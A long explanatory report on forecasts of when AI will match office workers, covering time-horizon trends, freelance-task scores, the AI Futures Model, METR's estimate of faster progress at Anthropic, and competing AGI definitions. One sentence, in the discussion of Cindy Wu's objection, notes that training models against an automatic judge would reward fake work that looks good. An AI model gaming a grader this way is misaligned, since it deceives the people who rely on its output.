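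It could be further behind if its horizon also grows more slowly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with data on how well AI does real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For September's best models, Naam reconstructs a test-based horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the test trend would predict.

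Part of this gap must come from the tasks themselves, because a company's real work includes vague or impossible requests that a test maker would throw out. Naam also inferred the test-based horizons from a broader index of AI ability instead of measuring them. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to ignore, and the slower growth is a bigger problem for the forecast than the gap.

The working-year date can also be too late for some jobs, an error that gets less attention. METR counts only coherent pieces of work as long tasks, so a thousand one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, an accounts clerk's year consists almost entirely of thousands of short tasks, and an AI could do most of them without a horizon close to 2,000 hours. The date is more relevant to someone who spends a year designing one software system.

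### Extending an automation rate

The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to what clients pay for, but it has far fewer results to extrapolate from. The best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 41.3 percent in November 2026. A straight line through those two points gains three percentage points a month, reaching 90 percent 16 months after the second point and 100 percent less than four months later. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so they can't follow that line indefinitely.

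Forecasters usually work with odds to avoid projecting a pass rate above 100 percent. A model that passes 90 percent of projects passes nine for every one it fails, so its odds are 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, and they can rise forever without the pass rate exceeding that limit.

| Automation rate | Passes per failure | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.026 | −3.66 |
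| 41.3% | 0.70 | −0.35 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |

The log-odds rose by 3.31 in thirteen months, or about 0.25 a month, and must rise another 2.55 to reach the level for 90 percent. At the same rate, that takes ten months, which gives a date of September 2027. (Treating the thirteen-month interval as exactly one year gives nine months.) If the rate halves, the wait doubles to about 20 months, and the date moves to July 2028.

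Higher standards take longer to reach. For 95 percent, the odds would have to grow 27-fold, as much as they grew over the thirteen months, so that would take about another thirteen months at the current slope. Reaching 99 percent would take about 19 months.

A forecaster who drew this kind of line in July 2026, from 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent, would have predicted 41.3 percent for January 2027. Claude Fable 5.2 reached that score two months early. That is a respectable result for such a simple method, but it is one success, and it depended on a single model that scored twice as high as its nearest competitors.

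Statisticians also use a curve called the complementary log-log, which approaches 100 percent faster than the log-odds curve. Fitted to the same two scores, it reaches 90 percent in about six months, while the straight line takes sixteen. All three curves pass exactly through both scores, so the data cannot show which one is right. Luck in which projects passed matters less than the choice of curve, and might shift the answer by about two months either way.

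A more basic problem is that the highest achievable score may be below 100 percent, since even a second competent freelancer would probably fail some projects. If that freelancer failed a fifth of them, AI of the same quality would level off at around 80 percent and never reach 90, however steeply its scores had risen before. Nobody has published a score for a second professional, which would be the most useful number to add to this forecast.

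Some of the past gains also came from larger budgets and from adding a second agent to review the work. Evaluators can add a reviewer only once, and budgets can't keep growing if the AI is to stay cheaper than a freelancer. The remaining projects may also be harder, since AI presumably passes the easier ones first. I therefore consider September 2027 an early date for reaching 90 percent on this test, and I find the date implied by a slope half as steep at least as plausible.

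### The MIT study of text-based tasks

The MIT research group FutureTech covered a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from the tasks in the US government's occupational database and kept those on which a language model could save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. They wrote realistic examples of more than 6,000 of these tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings.

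The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9, judging it as a manager would. Anything below 7 needed editing or redoing. A 7 met the minimum requirements without changes, an 8 was as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 was better than that. Across all the models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9.

The share of hour-and-a-half human tasks that the best models could do at a minimally sufficient level rose steadily, from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues extended this trend on the log-odds scale and projected success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on task length.

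A rough version of the calculation converts success rates to odds. A rate of 60 percent means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 70 percent means 2.3 to 1, so the odds grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If that growth continues, the odds will pass 10 to 1, a success rate of 91 percent, around the start of 2030. The projected success rate is 85 to 96 percent for answers as good as an average worker's and 78 to 91 percent for better answers.

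This is much slower than the freelance trend, in which the odds grew 27-fold in about a year. The two studies tested different abilities. The models in the MIT study wrote a single answer of up to 700 words, while the freelance agents used professional software for hours and could check their own work. The MIT data also end in 2025, before the models responsible for most of the freelance gains existed.

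The study also shows why a doubling time can mislead. By METR's method, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's own figure. Yet the success rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Both are true because task length had little effect on success. When a task took ten times as long, the success rate fell from 60 percent to about 53 percent. In METR's earlier data, the same change would lower it from 60 percent to about 34 percent. In the MIT data, raising the success rate by just two points therefore doubles the task length models can handle at a given success rate. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

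The flat curve in the MIT results points to gradual improvement across nearly all text-based work. If AI instead handled all one-hour tasks before it could manage any ten-hour ones, workers with short tasks would lose them suddenly. Success rates ranged from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in the text-based parts of installation and repair, with office and administrative support at 64 percent.

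How much the 2030 figure means for jobs depends on what "minimally sufficient" means. A score of 7 is the lowest that needs no editing, and the rater had to imagine whether a manager would accept the work. Every task also came with all the necessary information, so the models did not have to open files, find out what a colleague meant or exchange messages with a client. An accountant's explanation of a variance could easily score 7 but rest on the wrong ledger entry, and nobody would notice without seeing the ledger. Even at a 90 percent success rate, one answer in ten needs more work, and nothing shows which one.

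Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. That label now looks doubtful, since their trend stops in 2025 and evidence from 2026 suggests that progress has sped up. The projection is more useful as a cautious estimate of when AI will handle most self-contained writing and analysis, and even this estimate falls around 2030.

### The AI Futures Model

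The methods so far extend a trend without asking what drives it. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, simulates the causes instead, including the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. Its model has three main milestones for the purposes of office work:

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
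| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work |

The last milestone would include all office work. That is a much higher standard than outperforming most people, so a forecaster who accepts the model should expect AI to meet the lower standard sooner.

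The model's main inputs are computing power, human researchers, and the AI's coding skill and research taste, which is the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results. Progress speeds up as AI improves at both skills. Better coding makes experiments quicker to carry out, but they still need computing power, so faster coding eventually stops helping much. The model runs many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the spread of the results gives the probabilities. Some of these values come from data, and the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

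The forecast for the first milestone originally depended on METR's time horizons, and the forecasters had to guess which horizon an automated coder would need. In April 2026, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his guess for the required horizon at 80 percent success from three years to one year after a single new model impressed him, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). If the horizon doubles every four months, as he assumes, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

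Forecasters also had to guess whether each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last. Suppose the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The horizon then reaches a working year after 17 months, instead of the 22 it would take if the doubling time stayed constant, and becomes infinite after 36 months. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent longer than the last, the horizon reaches a working year after 29 months and never becomes infinite. The data so far fit either assumption reasonably well.

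*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the method the group preferred by August, which is to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate from that figure. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times, a gain of 1 over working without AI. An automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times, or a gain of 19. Reaching it takes 4.2 doublings of the gain, and at five months per doubling the date is May 2028. But the starting figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times, while a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low.

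Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the speed in the group's scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts, professional-grade forecasters and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. The model's dates have also moved a great deal for reasons other than new evidence. A redesign in December 2025 pushed its forecast for full coding automation back by three to five years, mostly because the group changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research.

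### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026 the forecasts moved sharply in the other direction. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

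The main public evidence that AI progress has sped up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

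These differences have a large effect on dates. Progress that would have taken four years at the old pace takes two years at double that pace, almost three at 1.4 times, and more than three and a half at 1.1 times.

Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, so they have to trust the judgement of evaluators who have seen it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it took no payment.

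It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress jumped once or is now permanently faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with one unusually strong model. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation less convincing, because they continue the steeper trend. A single jump would bring every date forward by the same number of months, while a steeper trend would bring distant dates forward by more. If the trend keeps getting steeper, even distant dates could become very close. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year.

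The AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecast around METR's estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

They therefore tried several simpler methods alongside the model. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave a date between July and September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027.

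All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that dominates top experts before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them use data from Anthropic or from METR's report on the company. If Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or its models do unusually well on the tests in the index, that one error will make several of the dates too early. The February 2027 result is especially fragile because it relies on a model that a surprising observation had just shown to be wrong, and uses only the few simulated futures that happened to match that observation. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

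A date for office work depends on the step from AI research to other jobs, which the AI Futures Project says its model handles only very roughly. One argument for this step is that a superhuman AI researcher could work out how to train AI for accounting or law as well as for programming. But training works best when a computer can check the answer, and work such as negotiation allows no quick check. Better researchers would still have to wait for the results or find a substitute for them. Lorica (2026) similarly notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's estimate comes from tasks with clear answers.

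The early evidence on this step is mixed. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on freelance projects that range from architecture to animation, so the recent gains extend beyond programming. But METR's November tests showed a weakness within AI research itself. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An office manager's hardest decisions resemble those two tasks more than they resemble fixing a bug.

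## Who expects it when, and why do they disagree?

Well-known forecasters give dates from early 2027 to about 2040 for AI that can do office work as well as people. They have mostly seen the same test results, so part of the spread must come from how they interpret them. Another part comes from the fact that they are predicting different events.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | What will have happened | Date |
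|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | February 2026 | AI performs most professional tasks at a human level | February to August 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | October 2025 | Agents work like employees | About 2035 |
| Ege Erdil, researcher at Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

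Suleyman and Erdil could both be right, because AI could become good at most professional tasks many years before it automates everything. But Patel's and Karpathy's forecasts conflict, because AI that matched the best experts in every field by 2030 would surely also make a competent employee.

### The early dates

Suleyman told the Financial Times that AI would reach "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks", according to Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*. He expected AI to fully automate most work done at a computer within 12 to 18 months, and gave accounting, law, marketing and project management as examples. He based this forecast on the exponential growth in computing power.

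That reason explains why AI keeps improving, but not how much it must improve to do office work. Suleyman also combined two separate claims. His claim about performance is ambitious but not absurd, because the straight log-odds line through the freelance scores reaches 90 percent in September 2027, a month after the period he gave ends. However, the freelance test leaves out project management, one of his four examples.

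The claim about full automation is much weaker, since full automation also requires firms to reorganise their work. Angelo reports that when Suleyman spoke, lawyers and accountants were using AI for jobs such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity. Suleyman also has an obvious commercial interest. He wants Microsoft to build its own leading models and rely less on OpenAI, and he expects every organisation to have an AI designed for its needs.

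Patel came to expect an early date only recently, and for a different reason. In 2025 Patel put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60 percent, according to the Limitless Podcast. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. AI would then make so much progress in one year that it would equal the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

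Models' progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, but in September 2026 a model solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method improves its models, which it can measure.

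Patel also cites figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At Anthropic, Claude led more than 26 percent of AI research work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures show how much researchers rely on AI, but spending seven times as much on agents doesn't necessarily lead to seven times as many discoveries.

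Patel does not think today's models could take over office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace a video editor. The 2030 date depends on automated research producing as much progress in one year as there was from GPT-3, released in 2020, to GPT-6. Technology companies, including one that sells tools for AI agents, advertise on Patel's podcast, but this is a smaller financial interest than Suleyman's.

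### The later dates

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later directed AI at Tesla, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that it would take a decade to get agents right. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he was thinking of agents as employees or interns, and said they lacked the intelligence and context for most of the work. Fortune (2025) reports that he knew his timeline was several times longer than many public predictions.

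Karpathy's opinion of agents soon improved sharply. Wiblin notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that Karpathy called them "slop" in October and "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" two months later. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026* (2026), Karpathy called December 2025 an inflection point for agents and said he had never felt more behind as a programmer. Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) that he joined the company in May to work on pre-training, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge.

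Karpathy didn't give a new date with any of this. People who still quote the decade as his current view have weak evidence for it, but his praise was mostly about programming, so he may still expect other office work to take years. He also now works for a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress, which he did not when he made the forecast.

Erdil's date has moved too. In Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a transcript of a 2025 interview, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution. They argued that more horsepower was only part of that change, because farming, transport, law, finance and cities all had to change as well. Thirty years from 2025 is 2055, so if Erdil meant roughly the same event both times, the forecast came forward by 15 years in about a year and a half.

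The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether AI can speed up its own development without more computing power. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about this. In the scenario they discussed, better AI uses a fixed supply of chips and data more efficiently, which produces still better AI, until a decade of progress takes six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

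A forecaster whose median is 2040 can therefore still assign a good deal of probability to the next few years. Erdil co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize and now works for Google DeepMind, so commercial interests do not explain the late date.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is sceptical for another reason. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This argument is about deployment, so it is compatible with AI becoming capable of the work quite early. Narayanan too has an interest, because he is writing a book that presents AI as a "normal technology".

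The Forecasting Research Institute collected monthly forecasts from a much larger group, 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The closest question was about a scenario of rapid progress similar to what some company leaders predict. On average, the experts gave it a 23 percent chance by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent by then.

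A later survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, included 69 economists and 52 AI specialists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists expected white-collar jobs to hold roughly steady, and to stall if AI progressed rapidly, Morningstar reports in *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Neither survey gives a date for AI matching office workers, and both came before most of AI's gains in 2026.

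### Does success on checkable tasks carry over?

A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, but nobody can check a hiring plan that quickly. If skill at work that can be checked quickly carries over to work that can't, Patel's date is reasonable. If it doesn't, AI could become superhuman at AI research while remaining mediocre at management.

METR found that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This is evidence about how soon AI can do AI research, but not about how soon a superhuman AI researcher would become an expert at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that many people missed this distinction when they shortened their forecasts in November. People with late dates usually think the step from AI research to other fields will be slow because AI companies must first collect data from those fields, so they can accept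 METR's whole report without changing their dates.

Tadepalli is right about this, and the point counts against the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast more than against the others, because that forecast leaves little time for the second step. But the point doesn't show that the step will be slow. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not studied it closely.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), instead describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields, even in mathematics. Patel quotes Ord and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

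Patel's main answer is that learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for ordinary text and images too. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for all sorts of work. Patel therefore expects researchers to improve AI by working on abilities they can measure, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

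Data from other fields may also matter less than the sceptics think. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which doesn't require experts in fields such as law or accounting. The finding covers only pre-training, and teaching a model to do a job to a professional standard may still require people from that profession.

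Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because a model will learn to exploit a bad one. The Remote Labor Index supports Wu's objection, because training models to satisfy its automatic judge would have rewarded fake work that looked good.

Tadepalli also has doubts about the first step. METR did not rule out that Anthropic's researchers simply had more computing power for experiments. If that supply had grown at twice its usual rate, one model of AI progress implies that overall progress would have been 1.24 times the usual amount, even with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power.

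Employees' own estimates are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI sped up their work by as much as 12 times. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were really 7 times, Anthropic should fire 98 percent of its researchers rather than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of headcount, or 30 percent of the team's computing power, which implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, so that figure excludes any speed-up from older models.

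Evidence from office work supports both sides. Fable 5.2 improved on freelance projects in fields well beyond programming, but its work still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. Wiblin describes more unusual attempts to measure the gap, including simulated vending machines and a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

The ideal test would use a model whose developer had tried to improve only its mathematics and programming. If professionals found that its legal drafting and project planning had improved about as much, Patel would be largely right. Companies don't reveal enough about their training for outsiders to run that test. The next best test is to compare how quickly results on work like Epoch's and METR's time horizons improve in 2027. If time horizons quadruple and an employer still has to rewrite nearly everything the models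 produce, the later dates become more convincing.

### Can models learn on the job?

New employees stop making most of their mistakes once they hear about them, but current models are poor at learning this way. Patel says he has spent a year and a half arguing that this weakness makes models less productive, so people who predict early dates don't necessarily dispute the problem, but they expect it to go away.

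A short test can hide how much learning on the job matters. Suppose a new accountant gets 20 percent of entries wrong in the first month and 3 percent after a year, while a model gets 8 percent wrong throughout. The model would look far better in a one-week trial, but the employer would be better off with the accountant for most of a long career.

Kokotajlo expects the weakness to disappear fairly quickly once AI does its own research, because automated researchers would find ways to make models learn from less data. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on automating AI research first, so it can't count as separate support for an early date. Agents can already use a simpler remedy, which is to write down each correction and read their notes before the next task. That should work for a rule such as "this customer always pays late", and much less well for matters of taste, as with Epoch's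 graphs.

Video games will provide some evidence soon. Erdil, whose forecast is the latest of the four, expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for computer games. How much practice the AI needs will be better evidence than whether it wins. A person can learn a new game in an evening, and a model that needs the equivalent of several years of play would not learn an office's habits in a month.

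An employer could test this more directly by giving an agent and a new employee the same job for six months, with the same corrections and access to the same files. If the agent's error rate fell as fast as the employee's, this reason for expecting a late date would no longer hold.

### How expensive are the last few errors?

Karpathy based his estimate of a decade partly on his time at Tesla. *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents* quotes an interview in which he calls progress a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine, 99 percent is the second and 99.9 percent is the third. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he says, and in about five years at Tesla his team got through two or three.

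That is 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. The freelance trend from the previous section implies a much faster pace:

| Success rate | Faulty results per 1,000 | Time after reaching 90%, at Tesla's pace | Time after reaching 90%, on the freelance trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 1.7 to 2.5 years | 9 months |
| 99.9% | 1 | 3.3 to 5 years | 18 months |

The two columns rest on the same assumption about the shape of progress. Each extra nine adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, so a team that adds nines at a steady rate moves along the straight line that forecasters draw through the freelance scores. Karpathy's argument is therefore compatible with extrapolation itself. The disagreement is about how long each nine takes, which nobody knows yet because no model has come close to 90 percent on the freelance projects.

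Test results from 2025 give Karpathy some support. Epoch AI reports that the best score on an earlier version of OSWorld rose from 24.5 to 72.6 percent during the year. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, it rose from 71.7 to 80.9 percent. The first gain is four times as large as the second in log-odds, so progress was much slower on the test where models already did well. Faulty questions may explain part of the difference, because 5 to 10 percent of the programming problems probably contain errors, which would keep even a perfect programmer from scoring 99 percent.

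Office work is more forgiving than driving because someone can check a spreadsheet before it is used, whereas a car can't stop in the middle of a turn for review. But checking takes time. If a model processes 1,000 invoices and makes ten mistakes, a person still has to look at all 1,000 to find them. Cutting the mistakes from 100 to ten reduces the time spent on corrections but barely reduces the time spent checking. The large time savings come only when the employer trusts the system enough to stop checking. Programmers already have this problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study in which human review absorbed the time that coding agents saved, so teams produced more code without finishing more software.

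Fable 5.2 already scores close to 90 percent on OSWorld 2.1, so results on that test should soon show how quickly AI can go from 90 percent reliability to 99 percent. A score near 99 percent by the autumn of 2027 would fit the freelance trend, while Tesla's pace would imply reaching it in the second half of 2028 or in 2029. If scores stalled in the mid-nineties, the result would be harder to interpret until someone checked the test for errors.

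### How past forecasts turned out

The AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about how AI would progress that year, and Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results. Most had some experience in AI, and they were unusually optimistic about how fast it would advance. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
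|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

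The forecasts of AI ability were good, with two close to exact, two too low and one too high. Revenue was almost double what these enthusiasts expected, and their forecast of public concern about AI was more than three times too high.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year's test scores about as well as those who expected them later. We therefore can't use a good record on those predictions to decide whether to believe Patel or Erdil. Epoch points out that Erdil and forecasters with early dates disagree mainly about how much we can learn about real work from the scores.

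Since then, forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd reports that in December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI did so in less than two years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI would even substantially help with such a problem by 2030. Todd also expected AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and models had already reached 94 percent by September 2026.

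Forecasts about the economy have a more mixed record. Most of the institute's forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and people used it for 5.7 percent. But most also correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. The evidence that AI forecasts are too cautious comes mainly from tests and revenue.

Opinion also swings more than the evidence does. Forecasters moved their dates earlier in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and pushed them back later that year, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. Karpathy gave his estimate of a decade while dates were moving back, and Patel gave his estimate of 2030 during a third swing, after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the latest change is in the right direction but worries that some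 people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

Company leaders were the main group to forecast too early, and Todd thinks they were only slightly off. What they promised in six months usually took six to 18. Applying the same ratio to Suleyman's forecast of 12 to 18 months gives a date between February 2027 and August 2030.

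## How much does the definition of AGI change the date?

The definition of AGI can move the date by a few years or by several decades. In late October 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and a "general" one, which must also assemble a model car, in November 2030. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to beat people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. The extra time needed for robots probably explains little of the 69-year gap in the survey and an unknown part of the three-year gap on Metaculus.

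### The main definitions

The best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company now puts less emphasis on the term. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, rewrote its principles in 2026 to deal more with the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

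In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a five-level scale of AGI based only on non-physical tasks. According to METR's *AGI*, a system at the lowest level, "Emerging", matches unskilled people at these tasks, and one at the highest, "Superhuman", outperforms every skilled person. ChatGPT and Gemini counted as emerging AGI when METR described the scale, because they had a broad range of abilities but were still worse than the median skilled person in most fields.

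Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses two thresholds. Minimal AGI can do the mental tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI can also do what only exceptional people can do, such as developing a scientific theory or composing a symphony. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes an interview in which Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. By late November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

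Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he expected one within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reports in *'It's Soon'* (2026). He has also proposed a very hard test of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

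In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure it with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten mental abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, and each ability counts for a tenth of the score.

*Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy* (Torenberg, Smith and Patel, 2025) discusses several competing definitions of AGI. Dwarkesh Patel has used both a broad and a narrow one. His "ultimate definition" was a system that can do about 98 percent of jobs at least as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person, according to CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*. For near-term debates, he found it more useful to ask when AI can automate 95 percent of white-collar work.

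| Definition | Physical tasks | Compared with | Range of tasks | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not excluded | People in general | Most economically valuable work | Capability | None |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Excluded | Unskilled people up to the best skilled people | Non-physical tasks | Capability | None |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Excluded | Most people | Typical mental tasks | Capability | Over 50% before 2028 |
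| Legg's full AGI | Excluded | Exceptional people | All human cognition | Capability | 3 to 6 years after minimal AGI |
| Hassabis's AGI | Not mentioned | Exceptional people | All human cognition | Capability | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not tested | A well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities | Capability | None |
| Patel's broad definition | Included | Human workers | 98% of jobs | Capability, speed and cost | None |
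| Patel's narrow definition | Excluded | Human workers | 95% of white-collar work | Capability | None |

METR also lists two definitions based on economic results, $100 billion in profits and 10 percent growth in the world economy. Both depend on deployment, and the profit figure is a particularly poor guide to ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that helps a billion people a little but can't do anyone's whole job.

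### What leaving out physical work changes

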